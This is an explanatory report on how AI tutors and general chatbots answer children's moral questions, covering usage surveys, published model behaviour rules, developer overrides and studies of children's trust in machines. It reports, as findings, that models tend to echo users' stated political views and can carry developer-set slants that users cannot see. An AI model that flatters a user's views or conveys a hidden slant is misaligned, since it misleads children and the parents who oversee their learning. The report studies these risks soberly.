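# Whose moral views AI tutors should convey to children, and how openly

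## AI tutors and the moral questions children ask them

An AI tutor is a conversational AI system that helps a person under 18 learn. Some companies sell them as tutors, but most teenagers who study with AI use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. A child can ask either kind of product anything, including moral questions that the adults around them disagree about. The people who build and supervise AI tutors therefore have to decide what answer the child gets, whose moral views, if any, it conveys, and how much to tell the child and the parents about where the answer came from.

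### A mathematics tutor on WhatsApp

Rori is a chatbot that gives mathematics practice over WhatsApp, mainly to middle-school pupils from low-income families in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda. Pupils use it in class and at home. Two researchers worked with its developers to add a short conversation, run by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 language model, about how practice improves ability. In *Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System*, Levonian and Henkel (2024) describe the safeguards they built and some problems they left open. One is how the tutor should respond when a pupil sincerely asks, "Is it okay to get pregnant before you are married?" They considered three options: a standard "it depends", no response to the question, or a message saying that the tutor cannot discuss the topic. They offered the question as an example and did not choose among the options.

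The tutor's filter checked every message, whether from the pupil or the tutor, against a list of curse words, then used a statistical model to score it for harassment, hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content. If a message was mildly offensive, the tutor asked the pupil for a more appropriate one. If it suggested self-harm or a threat, the tutor ended the chat and alerted staff. Between February and May 2024, 8,168 students sent 54,384 messages, and the filter flagged fewer than 8 in every 10,000.

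A polite question about pregnancy and marriage would probably have passed the filter because it is not abuse, and GPT-3.5 would then have produced whatever answer its training made likely. But Rori's chat left little room for such a question because, unlike a general chatbot, it stopped after ten turns and kept steering back to its subject.

Each of the three replies also conveys a message to the pupil. A pupil who is told "it depends" learns that pregnancy before marriage is sometimes acceptable, which some of the families in those four countries presumably deny. A pupil who gets no response may conclude that the question was shameful. Telling the pupil that the tutor cannot discuss the topic is more candid, but it marks the topic as off limits and leaves the pupil to ask somebody else or nobody. Levonian and Henkel thought that acknowledging different valid opinions is often good teaching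 but can be inappropriate in "particularly sensitive or egregious" cases. They left the question of how to sort the cases to future research.

### How a chatbot produces an answer, and why moral questions reach it

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits the conversation into tokens (words or parts of words), computes a probability for every token that might come next, and selects one. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing, then train it further towards the kinds of answer that human raters prefer or that fit a company's published behaviour rules. A firm that builds a tutor on such a model adds developer instructions, such as to keep to mathematics or to write for a 13-year-old. The model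 receives these instructions before the conversation starts, and the child usually never sees them.

Older tutoring programs gave hints written in advance, so a pupil could get a moral opinion from one only if an author had put it there. A language model can give a pupil an opinion on premarital pregnancy without anyone having written one or even thought about the subject.

Ordinary schoolwork raises many moral questions. A pupil writing about *Huckleberry Finn* has to judge whether Huck is right to help Jim escape from slavery. An essay on Hiroshima is hard to write without asking whether the bombing was justified, and biology classes cover animal experiments and embryos. Pupils can also ask a chatbot whether using it to cheat is so bad. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, a Pew Research Center survey, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found that 59% of American teenagers think students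 at their school use AI to cheat at least somewhat often.

Children also bring their private lives to the chatbots they use for homework. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a 15-year-old in Texas who practises test questions with chatbots. Frightened of failing a chemistry test, the teenager kept asking ChatGPT "Will I be OK?" Another young person, answering a survey question about what adults do not know, wrote: "Sometimes we use it for advice on friends or dating or whatever." Advice on friends is often moral advice, such as whether to tell on a friend or whether they have to forgive one.

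### How many children use AI tutors

That last remark comes from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the fullest recent survey of American children's AI use. The organisation, which campaigns for children's safety online, surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. It found that 67% had used an AI chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12. Among children who used any kind of AI, 85% used it for schoolwork, and almost half did so every week. Of all the children surveyed, 23% would take a schoolwork question to a chatbot before any person, as would 38% of 16- and 17-year-olds.

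Teenagers' use of chatbots for schoolwork has grown fast, though comparing the surveys somewhat exaggerates the growth. McClain and colleagues surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025 and found that 54% had used chatbots for schoolwork, while one in ten used them for all or most of it. The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) compares this with Pew's figure of 26% for 2024, but Pew asked only about ChatGPT that year. Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026) put the share at 70% by May 2026, based on a survey of 1,017 teenagers that asked about AI tools in general. Use looks similar outside the United States. El Mostrador's *Conclusiones PISA 2025* (2026) reports that most students in the OECD's international school study already use chatbots for school tasks.

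NPR reports a higher figure from a survey of 5,500 students, 90% of whom had used a chatbot. This figure deserves less weight because it is not a national estimate. The students came from 21 schools and school districts enrolled in the Jed Foundation's own programme, according to the foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Few of these children use a product designed for teaching. Of the teenagers in the May survey who used AI for schoolwork, 68% used general tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and only 14% used a tutor such as Khanmigo, made by the education charity Khan Academy. *Every child will get AI. Not every child will get a teacher* (Korchevskyi, 2026) recounts that Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, who had promised every student on the planet a personal AI tutor, admitted this year that most students were not using it.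 A definition of "AI tutor" limited to products sold under that name would miss most of the relevant conversations.

Many users are also younger than 13, the minimum age for the most popular chatbots. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports use by 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds. Its overall figure for ages 9 to 12, just under half, is lower than the 58% in the March survey, possibly because it appears to count use in free time.

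None of this shows how often children ask moral questions. The March survey covered seven uses of AI, from entertainment to health advice, but not moral questions. Even the estimates for personal conversation differ widely. Of the teenagers Pew surveyed, 12% had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot, while 37% of the young AI users in the March survey had discussed feelings or personal problems with one. The surveys differed in ages and wording, and children probably vary in what they count as support. It seems safe to say that a large minority of children talk to chatbots about matters in which moral questions come up.

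### Moral questions, and ways of teaching them

A moral question asks what is right or wrong. It differs from a factual question, which asks what is the case, and from a political one, which asks what governments and laws should do. Whether fish feel pain is a factual question, even if scientists disagree about it. Whether the state should tax beef is a political question. Whether it is wrong to eat animals is a moral question, and a person can think it is wrong and still oppose the tax. People mix the three kinds of question in conversation, which is one reason to separate them in analysis. Levonian and Henkel filed their pregnancy example under politically or culturally sensitive topics, but the pupil in it wants to know whether something is okay and asks nothing about law or government.

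Some moral questions have an answer that nearly everyone accepts, such as whether it is wrong to torture a cat for fun. A moral question is contested when informed adults in the same society disagree about it. This definition is hard to apply to a product used in several countries, such as Rori, because a question can be nearly settled in one country and widely disputed in another. Philosophers also dispute whether disagreement is enough to make a question open, since people may disagree simply because some of them are wrong.

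Directive teaching aims to bring the pupil to accept a particular answer. Non-directive teaching sets out a question and the reasons on each side without aiming at a particular answer. A gentle teacher who only asks questions is still teaching directively if she will accept only one conclusion. Most teachers do both, and are directive about fractions and perhaps non-directive about euthanasia. Rori's added conversation was directive. It opened by asking whether the pupil agreed that "Being smart is a choice you make, not the way you are", and its designers wanted the pupil to agree. That is a view about effort and character, which pupils received along with the mathematics, though few parents would object to it.

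Much of the argument over these methods concerns autonomy, a person's capacity to examine, revise and act on their own values. A 12-year-old has some of this capacity and is still developing the rest. People who want children to hear several views appeal to autonomy, and so do some who want children to have firm convictions first, who argue that a person needs values before they can examine them.

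### Who has a stake in the answer

The child has the most obvious stake, since the beliefs will be hers. She has a claim to honest answers and a fair chance to learn to judge for herself. She may also trust an AI tutor too much. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 42% of the children believed that AI can tell true from false, and 40% believed that AI is responsible for what it says.

Parents can claim the authority to raise their children in their own convictions, and many legal systems recognise it in some form. But parents often do not know that their children use chatbots, so they may not think to exercise that authority over them. In the Pew survey, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, while only about half of parents said their teenager did.

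Schools are responsible for what their pupils learn there, and the state can claim an interest in citizens being able to live together. Governments have also begun to fund AI tutors. Korchevskyi notes that the US Department of Education named them in its priorities for school grants this year. But schools cannot fully control which AI tools their pupils use. Among teenagers who used AI for schoolwork, 44% had found a tool blocked on a school network or device, and Common Sense Media found that 59% of those teenagers switched to a device of their own.

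The company can claim the freedom to decide what product it offers, and it takes the blame when an answer goes badly wrong. Often two companies are involved. In Rori's case, OpenAI trained the model and the tutor's designers chose its instructions.

Poorer children are likely to get more of whatever moral content chatbots' answers contain. Citing Pew's data, Korchevskyi reports that one in five teenagers from families with incomes under $30,000 does all or almost all of their homework with chatbots, compared with 7% of those from families with incomes of $75,000 or more.

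### One child, three questions and four policies

A hypothetical 12-year-old does her homework with a general chatbot. She is a year below the minimum age, which is fairly typical, and the company may have no reliable record of her age, let alone her family's religion. Over one school term, she asks the chatbot three moral questions.

After a history lesson on religious persecution, a student asks her AI tutor whether it is wrong to shut out a classmate because of her religion. She is thinking of a girl in her own class. Nearly every adult she knows would say yes, although some families prefer their children to find friends within their own faith. During a biology unit on food chains, she asks whether it is wrong to eat meat. Most of the adults around her eat it, some thoughtful people consider it a serious wrong, and her parents decide what the family eats. When abortion comes up in the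 news, she asks whether it is wrong. Informed adults disagree deeply about this, many of them from religious conviction, and the moral question is closely tied to the political question of what the law should allow.

The tutor's reply could follow one of four main policies. If the tutor teaches positions as right, it gives her an answer with reasons and aims to have her accept it. If it presents the main views, it explains what people on the different sides believe and why, without favouring any of them. If it guides her own reasoning, it supplies questions and prompts, which educators call scaffolding, so that she works out an answer and tests it herself. If it defers to parents, it either sends her to them for the answer or gives the one they have chosen. The tutor doesn't have to follow the same policy for all three questions, and could treat the abortion question quite differently from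 the classmate question.

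## How moral views get into a tutor's answers

When the 12-year-old asks her chatbot whether abortion is wrong, the reply depends on decisions people made earlier, mostly without children in mind, rather than on someone at the company picking one of the four policies for her. A developer chose the text its model learned from. Raters then rewarded some kinds of answer over others, and the company wrote rules for how the model should behave. If she uses a tutor that another firm built on the model, that firm added instructions, and her school or parents may have changed some settings. Finally, her own wording affects the answer, probably more than she realises.

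### Training text

The developer of a language model chooses which web pages, books and articles to train it on, and can remove spam or give extra weight to text it considers good, but writes almost none of the text itself. On abortion, a model learns from court judgments, sermons, medical leaflets, newspaper columns and many arguments between strangers, so the mix of views depends on who publishes a lot online. Americans have published a lot, while the families of Rori's pupils in Sierra Leone and Liberia have presumably published far less.

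At this stage, the model has no settled position on abortion. It will continue whatever text it is given, whether that is the opening of a bishop's letter or of an abortion-rights leaflet. The leading AI companies rarely publish their training text, so a parent cannot find out what it contains about abortion, and usually neither can the firm that built the tutor.

### Training on preferred answers

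The developer next trains the model to give the kind of answer people want. In the usual method, the model produces two replies to a question and a rater marks the better one. A second model learns to predict the raters' choices, and the developer adjusts the first model until its replies score well on those predictions. Another AI system can also rate the replies, using the company's written rules. If raters prefer a calm account of the abortion debate to a flat verdict, calm accounts become more likely, including on subjects no rater saw.

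The company writes the raters' instructions, and the raters also apply their own idea of what a good answer is. People outside the company seldom see either, but they can compare models before and after this training.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's surveys of American adults. For each question, it compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Models without the later training came closest to lower-income people, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. Models with that training came closer to liberal, well-educated and higher-income Americans. One OpenAI model gave a probability of more than 99% to approving of President Biden, although the public was divided.

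Those models are long out of date, and companies have since worked on political balance, so the shift may now be much smaller or go in another direction. But the study shows that this stage can change a model's expressed opinions a lot without anyone intending it.

### OpenAI's rule on moral questions

Behaviour rules are the first layer at which a company publicly states what it wants. The 27 October 2025 edition of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, sets a default for each kind of question (OpenAI, 2025). On factual questions, the model should follow the evidence. On moral questions, it should generally present relevant context, including laws, social norms and differing cultural perspectives, "without taking a stance". But it should clearly state that fundamental human rights violations, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong.

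Where people hold several significant views, the model should describe them fairly, give the strongest arguments for each, and give each space in proportion to how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it. Under this rule, the girl who asks about abortion gets an account of the main positions and no verdict, as under the second of the four policies.

The rule is not entirely clear, because OpenAI's example of a moral question is whether euthanasia should be legal, which is a political question in the sense used here. If the model follows the example closely, a child who asks whether abortion is wrong may get a survey of abortion laws, which would be informative but wouldn't address her question.

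The human rights exception raises a harder problem, because both sides of the abortion debate can invoke it. Many opponents believe abortion kills a human being who has a right to life, while many supporters believe a ban violates a woman's rights over her own body. OpenAI presumably meant the exception to cover violations that nearly everybody now recognises. But then the exception depends on how widely people agree, and mentioning human rights adds little. A company following this principle in the United States in 1850 would have had its model present both sides of the slavery debate.

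The girl's other two questions fall in between. OpenAI wants a plain answer where there is "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective", and its example is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. Shutting out a classmate because of her religion is more serious than that and much less serious than genocide. A model could reasonably answer that it is wrong, or mention families who prefer friendships within their faith. Even where the answer is plain, OpenAI tells the model not to "try to persuade the user", which stops short of directive teaching.

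OpenAI's closest example to the question about meat is a user asking whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The model should set out the advantages of each. OpenAI rejects a sample reply that leads with the ethical case for adoption because its moralistic tone might put off people who have good reasons to use a breeder. A reply about meat that opened with the suffering of animals would presumably fail for the same reason. But someone who thinks eating meat is gravely wrong will see the balanced reply as taking a side, because it treats eating meat as an acceptable option. OpenAI acknowledges that its principle may be controversial because the model may stay neutral on things that some people consider wrong. It defends the principle by arguing that an AI assistant should "assist humanity, not... shape it", and that forming opinions is a core part of a person's autonomy.

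OpenAI also discourages refusing to discuss polarising topics. Under the heading "No topic is off limits", it describes such refusals as a form of agenda that implicitly endorses the status quo. Levonian and Henkel considered having Rori say that it cannot discuss premarital pregnancy. That message would go against OpenAI's default, though a developer could still require it.

### Who can override the rule

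Each part of the Model Spec has a level of authority. Nobody can override root rules, which mostly forbid serious harms. OpenAI's system rules come next, and OpenAI can vary them with the user's age. Developers' instructions follow, then users' requests. Guidelines have the least authority, and the model can set them aside without an instruction if the context suggests it. The rule on moral questions has user-level authority, so a developer or a user can override it with an explicit instruction.

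OpenAI uses affirmative action to show how a developer can change a model's answers. If a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, by default it may reply that it has no opinion and offer to present different perspectives. If the developer has told the model to answer from the point of view of someone who opposes affirmative action, the correct reply is "No", followed by an argument that the policy fights racial discrimination by discriminating on the basis of race. OpenAI marks the neutral reply as a violation in this case because it disobeys the developer. It also notes that the user may not know the developer has changed the default, and that some forms of intentional deception break its usage policies.

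A firm that sells tutors to Catholic schools could therefore tell the model to explain that abortion is gravely wrong, a firm with the opposite convictions could tell it to defend abortion, and either could tell it to decline the question. On paper, developers can even override the instruction to call slavery wrong, but OpenAI refers in the same sentence to separate rules on hateful and extremist content, which would probably stop a tutor from defending slavery in earnest.

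OpenAI justifies this latitude by trusting that developers who restrict users too much will lose out in an open market. That argument is weak when the users are children, because a school or ministry often chooses the tutor, the child cannot compare it with others, and the adults paying for it might even prefer one that gives slanted answers on abortion.

OpenAI holds its own consumer products to a stricter standard, which it encourages outside developers to follow but does not require. In ChatGPT, customisation should never override anything above the guideline level, and the model must avoid third-party changes whose biases or omissions would stop users forming informed opinions. Most children who study with AI use a general chatbot, so its default behaviour probably reaches more of them than any tutor company's instructions do. Children who use a tutor made for them have less protection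 against a hidden slant.

### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI replaced that edition on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models now need to understand human values well enough to judge situations their instructions do not cover. The new edition groups the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

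Two of the additions bear on moral questions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI added a default on supporting human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and another on following relevant social norms. The first favours helping the girl think through the abortion question. If the second covers moral opinions, it could matter a good deal in a town where nearly everyone considers abortion a sin. But it may well be mainly about how a model should behave, since OpenAI mentions social norms together with professional ones.

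The rules seem to have stayed mostly the same. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the two editions similar in philosophy and in practice. The red lines had not changed, the order of authority was fundamentally the same, and users could still explicitly override user-level rules. The girl's answer about abortion has probably not changed much, but Mowshowitz was judging the document as a whole, and individual clauses on moral questions may have changed.

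Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't help with difficult cases. The older edition's examples about genocide and tall athletes have the same problem. To answer a child's question about meat, a tutor needs an example where people dispute the answer, and the dog breeder example is about as close as OpenAI came.

Another change shows how much a company can alter without appearing to touch morality. Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that OpenAI dropped most of its style rules. Mowshowitz points out that the cuts included passages about kindness and loving humanity, and objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. Style now depends more on users' preferences, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

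### What OpenAI adds for teenagers

OpenAI has had separate rules for users aged 13 to 17 since December 2025. Its announcement, *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), bases these Under-18 Principles on four commitments. The model should put teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, encourage them to turn to people and trusted resources offline, treat them neither as small children nor as adults, and set clear expectations.

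The announcement also calls for extra care with suicide and self-harm, sexual or romantic roleplay, graphic material, risky activities and drugs, eating disorders and worries about appearance, and requests that the model keep a teenager's unsafe behaviour secret. Moral disagreement is not on the list. OpenAI adds that the general principles of the Model Spec still apply to teenagers, which suggests that a 15-year-old who asks about abortion should get much the same neutral account as an adult.

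The commitments could still change the reply. A model that encourages offline support may suggest that the girl talk to a parent or another adult she trusts, especially if her question sounds personal. The reply would then defer somewhat to parents, even though nobody had decided that parents should settle the moral question. OpenAI's undated comparison sheet, *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, also promises teenagers protection from "exposure to or promotion of harmful topics". If a safety system counts abortion as a sexual or medical risk, a teenager could get a more guarded answer about abortion than about meat, for reasons unrelated to how much adults disagree.

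In August 2026, OpenAI applied these rules in a product. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT with stronger safeguards and more help for studying. OpenAI automatically gives users this version if they say they are between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18.

The 12-year-old is too young for the teen version, but she would probably be given it anyway. OpenAI decided in 2025 to treat users as under 18 when its system was unsure of their age. If she writes like an adult and gave a false birthday, she may get the adult version instead. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated systems can make mistakes, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

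OpenAI tightened the under-18 rules at the same time. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The rules are meant to protect teenagers' relationships with real people, but the one about feelings could also affect moral answers. A reply such as "I'd feel terrible if I left her out" would come close to breaking it, while "leaving her out would hurt her" would not. OpenAI also began publishing tests of its models against standards for teenagers. The areas it names are self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content, so a model could pass every test while giving slanted answers about abortion.

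### Anthropic's and Google's rules

Anthropic takes a different approach but reaches a similar answer. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as rules of action, and contrasts it with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. The constitution, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who must serve people on every side of deep moral and political divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and should not volunteer its opinions on the most heated ones. If someone asks directly, it may decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one. In OpenAI's sample reply on affirmative action, the assistant denies having an opinion. The two replies would give a child different ideas of what she was talking to, even though neither tells her what to think.

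Anthropic also points out that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. This concern applies especially to tutors. A teacher with strong opinions on abortion reaches perhaps a hundred pupils a year, and other pupils have teachers with other opinions.

The constitution restricts Anthropic's own consumer app to adults, but recognises that Claude may still interact with minors, for example in products that other companies build on it. When there are signs that a user is a child, Claude should lean towards age-appropriate answers, but it should not guess at someone's age from weak evidence. Since 2024, Anthropic has let organisations build products for minors on Claude if they add safeguards such as age checks, content filters and monitoring, follow children's privacy law and tell users that they are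 dealing with AI. A 12-year-old who isn't allowed to open a Claude account can therefore use Claude through an AI tutor. These conditions cover safety, privacy and disclosure of AI use. They leave the tutor company to decide how its product answers her questions about abortion, within the constitution's limits on what companies can change.

Google has allowed some children under 13 to use its Gemini chatbot since 2025, through accounts that their parents supervise. According to Google's published overview of Gemini, the chatbot should give several viewpoints when neither primary sources nor expert consensus can settle a question, such as when a user asks it to name the best or worst of something. The three companies therefore have roughly the same default, and a child who switches between their chatbots will often get the same kind of reply. This protects her from one company's opinions,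 but if the shared default is a mistake, she has little chance of finding an alternative.

### Developer instructions and settings

Most of a tutor company's developer instructions have nothing to do with abortion, but they can still determine how the tutor answers a moral question about it. A tutor told to discuss only biology may explain how an embryo develops and stop there, and the girl may take the biology for the answer to her question. Usually, neither she nor her parents nor her teacher can read these instructions.

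Tutor companies also choose how much of a model maker's child-safety work to adopt. OpenAI has released a set of teen-safety policies that it encourages developers to adapt and extend. It says the set does not include all of the company's internal policies or safeguards. Rori's developers built their own filter, which had no category for moral disagreement.

Parents and schools get much coarser controls. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours and manage some features, and OpenAI alerts them in a limited set of dangerous situations. No setting named in the launch announcement lets parents choose which moral views their child hears or whether they hear more than one.

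Settings meant for other purposes can change how a tutor answers moral questions. OpenAI lets parents set hours when Study Mode, which guides pupils with questions, is on by default. A parent who turns it on to stop a child copying algebra answers might find that the chatbot also responds to a question about abortion with questions of its own.

### The child's own words

The girl can override the neutral default herself. OpenAI wants the model to argue for almost any point on the spectrum of opinion if a user asks. It approves, for example, of a reply that defends taxes to a user who wrote that taxes are bad and asked the model to change their mind. The girl could likewise ask for the best case against abortion for a school debate and get a one-sided answer. She would know that she had asked for one side, but a younger brother who read the reply might not.

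A child can also change the answer without meaning to. "Is it wrong to kill an unborn baby?" and "Is it wrong to end a pregnancy?" may describe the same act, but each wording suggests a different answer, and such cues affect how a model continues text. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) gave models short biographies in which imaginary users described their politics, then asked political questions. The models tended to pick the answer that the user would probably favour. A child could therefore hear her family's view repeated by what seems to be an independent source.

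Earlier conversations can also affect a tutor's answers. The October 2026 Model Spec has a new section on how memories and past conversations should inform the model's understanding of what a person wants. Mowshowitz summarises its advice as using this information without overgeneralising, and working it in silently or naturally where possible. That is sensible for a child who always wants examples from football. But if she mentioned her church youth group last month, that might affect what the tutor tells her about abortion today, and the reply might not show it.

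### Measuring the views that come out

Models only partly follow the rules their companies publish. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how well OpenAI's models followed 225 specific requirements in the company's Model Spec as it then stood. The test used 596 short conversations, each with a note on what a correct reply would look like. GPT-5 Thinking, itself one of the models under test, graded every reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

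A failure rate of 13% does not mean that a tutor would mishandle 13% of moral questions. Each requirement has fewer than three conversations, so readers can learn very little about any one requirement from the totals. Guo and Wolfe warn that they did not weight the tests by importance or by how often such situations arise, and that the conversations were simple, everyday ones with no attempts to trick the model. Children may be harder to answer well than the people in these tests, because they change the subject, leave out context and ask the same thing again when they dislike the reply.

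Scherrer and colleagues (2023) measured models' moral views directly in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They gave 28 models 687 scenarios with a fairly obvious right answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 that were deliberately ambiguous, such as whether to tell a white lie. Each scenario offered two actions, and they varied the wording of the question to see whether a model's choice was stable. In the obvious cases, most models chose what common sense recommends. In the ambiguous ones, most were uncertain, but some showed clear preferences, and models from commercial companies tended to agree with one another. A tutor built on a model with clear preferences could have leaned the same way on a disputed question each time a child asked it.

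Questionnaires are a poor guide to a model's moral views, however, because the answers depend on how the questions are asked. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) examined this problem using a popular political test of 62 statements, including one about whether abortion should be illegal. Researchers usually force models to choose one of the test's listed answers. When Röttger and colleagues stopped forcing a choice, the models answered differently, and rewording the instructions or letting the models write freely changed the results again. A parent therefore learns little from a forced choice on abortion about a tutor that would normally answer in four paragraphs without choosing.

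Real conversations are better evidence. *Values in the Wild* (Huang et al., 2025) used Claude to analyse about 700,000 anonymised conversations between Claude and its users, and kept the roughly 308,000 in which the reply involved some judgement. It identified 3,307 different values in Claude's replies, most often practical ones such as helpfulness and professionalism. Claude strongly supported the user's expressed values in 28% of the conversations and strongly resisted them in 3%. This agreement could be harmless, as most people bring reasonable values to a chatbot, but it is worth knowing about before giving a chatbot to a child who is trying out opinions. The percentages rely on Claude's classification of its own conversations, and they could be quite different for 12-year-olds with a tutor, because the users were adults on a consumer app.

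Questionnaires are useful for comparing models under identical conditions, or for checking whether a new version has shifted. But they test the model before a tutor company adds its instructions and before a child says anything. A better test would ask the finished tutor the girl's question about abortion many times, in her own spelling. The testers would change one thing at a time, such as her family's religion, the company's instructions or an earlier message that reveals her view. People who disagree about abortion would then need to judge the replies together, because raters who all share a view may not notice when an answer leans towards it.

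## How far a tutor's stated view can move a child

A slanted answer matters more the more readily children believe it. Most research on whom children believe is about facts, such as the names of objects. How far AI shifts moral and political opinions has been studied mostly in adults. Any estimate of how far a tutor could sway a 12-year-old who asks about abortion has to draw on both kinds of research.

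### Whom children believe

Children accept information from some people more readily than from others, which psychologists call selective trust. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the classic test, in which a child watches two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always wrongly. Both then offer information about something new, and preschoolers tend to accept it from the person who was right before. From about age four, children also favour people who are more knowledgeable, older, nicer or more familiar.

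Children also tend to believe a speaker who sounds sure, unless they have heard that speaker make mistakes. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, preschoolers sided with a confident speaker over a hesitant one in 59% of trials. When they had already heard the confident speaker make mistakes about familiar animals, the figure fell to about 40%.

Children get better at comparing sources during the early school years. *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* combined four studies of 374 children, in which one informant made fewer errors than the other. Four-year-olds chose between them at random. Seven-year-olds chose to ask the more accurate informant 80% of the time, but accepted that informant's answers only 59% of the time. Children seem to recognize the better source before they rely on it.

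A child can't use the best of these cues on moral questions. The 12-year-old can find out whether her tutor was right about fractions when her teacher marks her homework, but she has no similar way to check what it told her about abortion. She can still judge its moral views by how sure it sounds, how well she knows it and how good it is at fractions.

It is unclear whether a child who has found her tutor reliable in mathematics would also trust it on morals. Even three-year-olds prefer informants with expertise in the relevant field, according to *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience*, so she might decide that a mathematics tutor knows nothing special about right and wrong. But according to the same paper, young children often judge the informant rather than the information, so a child who thinks her tutor is clever may trust it on other subjects too.

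### Three small robots

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) suggested that machines could sway children in a situation where adults resisted them. The experiment adapted a test that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in 1951. Asch sat a volunteer among actors and asked everyone in turn which of three lines matched a fourth. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the actors all gave the same wrong answer, and volunteers went along with them about a third of the time.

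Vollmer and colleagues replaced the actors with three humanoid robots, each 58 centimetres tall. Twenty adults who sat with the robots did no worse than adults working alone, but another 20 who sat with human actors made more mistakes. The researchers then tested 43 children aged 7 to 9 at a primary school in the Plymouth area of England. Children who sat with the robots made more mistakes than children working alone, but only in the rounds where the robots were wrong. In those rounds, 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots'. Because that figure leaves out the answers they got right, children followed the robots in fewer than 74% of those rounds.

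The experiment had no group of children sitting with human actors, so it can't show whether robots sway children more or less than people do. The children may also have been deferring to the adult experimenter, who treated the robots as fellow participants. Vollmer, quoted by Bower in *Science News*, suggests that children may see a robot as "a social character" rather than a machine.

An AI tutor exerts a different kind of pressure because it is one voice rather than three, and the child usually reads its answer alone. In Asch-type experiments, people conform much less when even one other person disagrees with the majority or when they write their answers privately. But they conform more when the right answer is less obvious, and it is far less obvious for a question about abortion than for one about the length of a line.

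### Voice assistants and chatbots

More recent studies have looked at devices that children use, and at whom children choose to believe rather than whether they give in to a group. Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, asked 310 children aged 4 to 6 whom they would go to with questions such as why it rains. In one experiment, children chose between a voice assistant such as Alexa and another child. In the second, they chose between the assistant and a teacher. Children preferred the assistant both times.

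The children also judged the assistant's explanations less harshly than the teacher's. Some explanations were circular, such as that the lights turn on because the switch is turned on. Children were evenly split on whether the teacher was good at explaining when the teacher gave circular explanations, but most still rated the assistant as good when it did the same.

The comparison probably favoured the assistant, since each child chose the device they knew best, while the teacher was only a picture. Six-year-olds also leaned more towards the teacher than four-year-olds did, so the preference for the assistant may weaken as children get used to school.

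Children who trust a tutor on facts may not trust it as much on social matters. In *The Minds That Matter*, children chose between robots with different mental capacities, including a "Mind" robot and a "Heart" robot. From about age seven and a half, they favoured the Mind robot on factual questions but chose the two equally often in a social task. A question about shutting out a classmate is closer to the social task, so a tutor's reputation for cleverness may matter less there. Because the children chose only between robots, the study doesn't show how much they would trust either one compared with a parent.

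Older students can be misled by how an answer sounds. *From initial trust to critical reconstruction* reports interviews about using AI in science, in which 16 of 21 upper secondary students described trusting an answer at first because it sounded fluent, technical and confident. Students who were confident in their own knowledge of science did this less. Few 12-year-olds can be as confident about the ethics of abortion. A less confident tone might help, since *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) cites research in which learners adopted fewer wrong answers when a chatbot expressed uncertainty.

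Children may also take in a chatbot's views without knowing their source. Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, showed 37 children aged 6 to 10 short texts and pictures and asked whether a teacher or a "SmartBot" had made them. Although 95% of the children knew that the SmartBot was not alive, they were right only 49% of the time, no better than guessing, while adults were right 59% of the time.

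### Moral advice to adults

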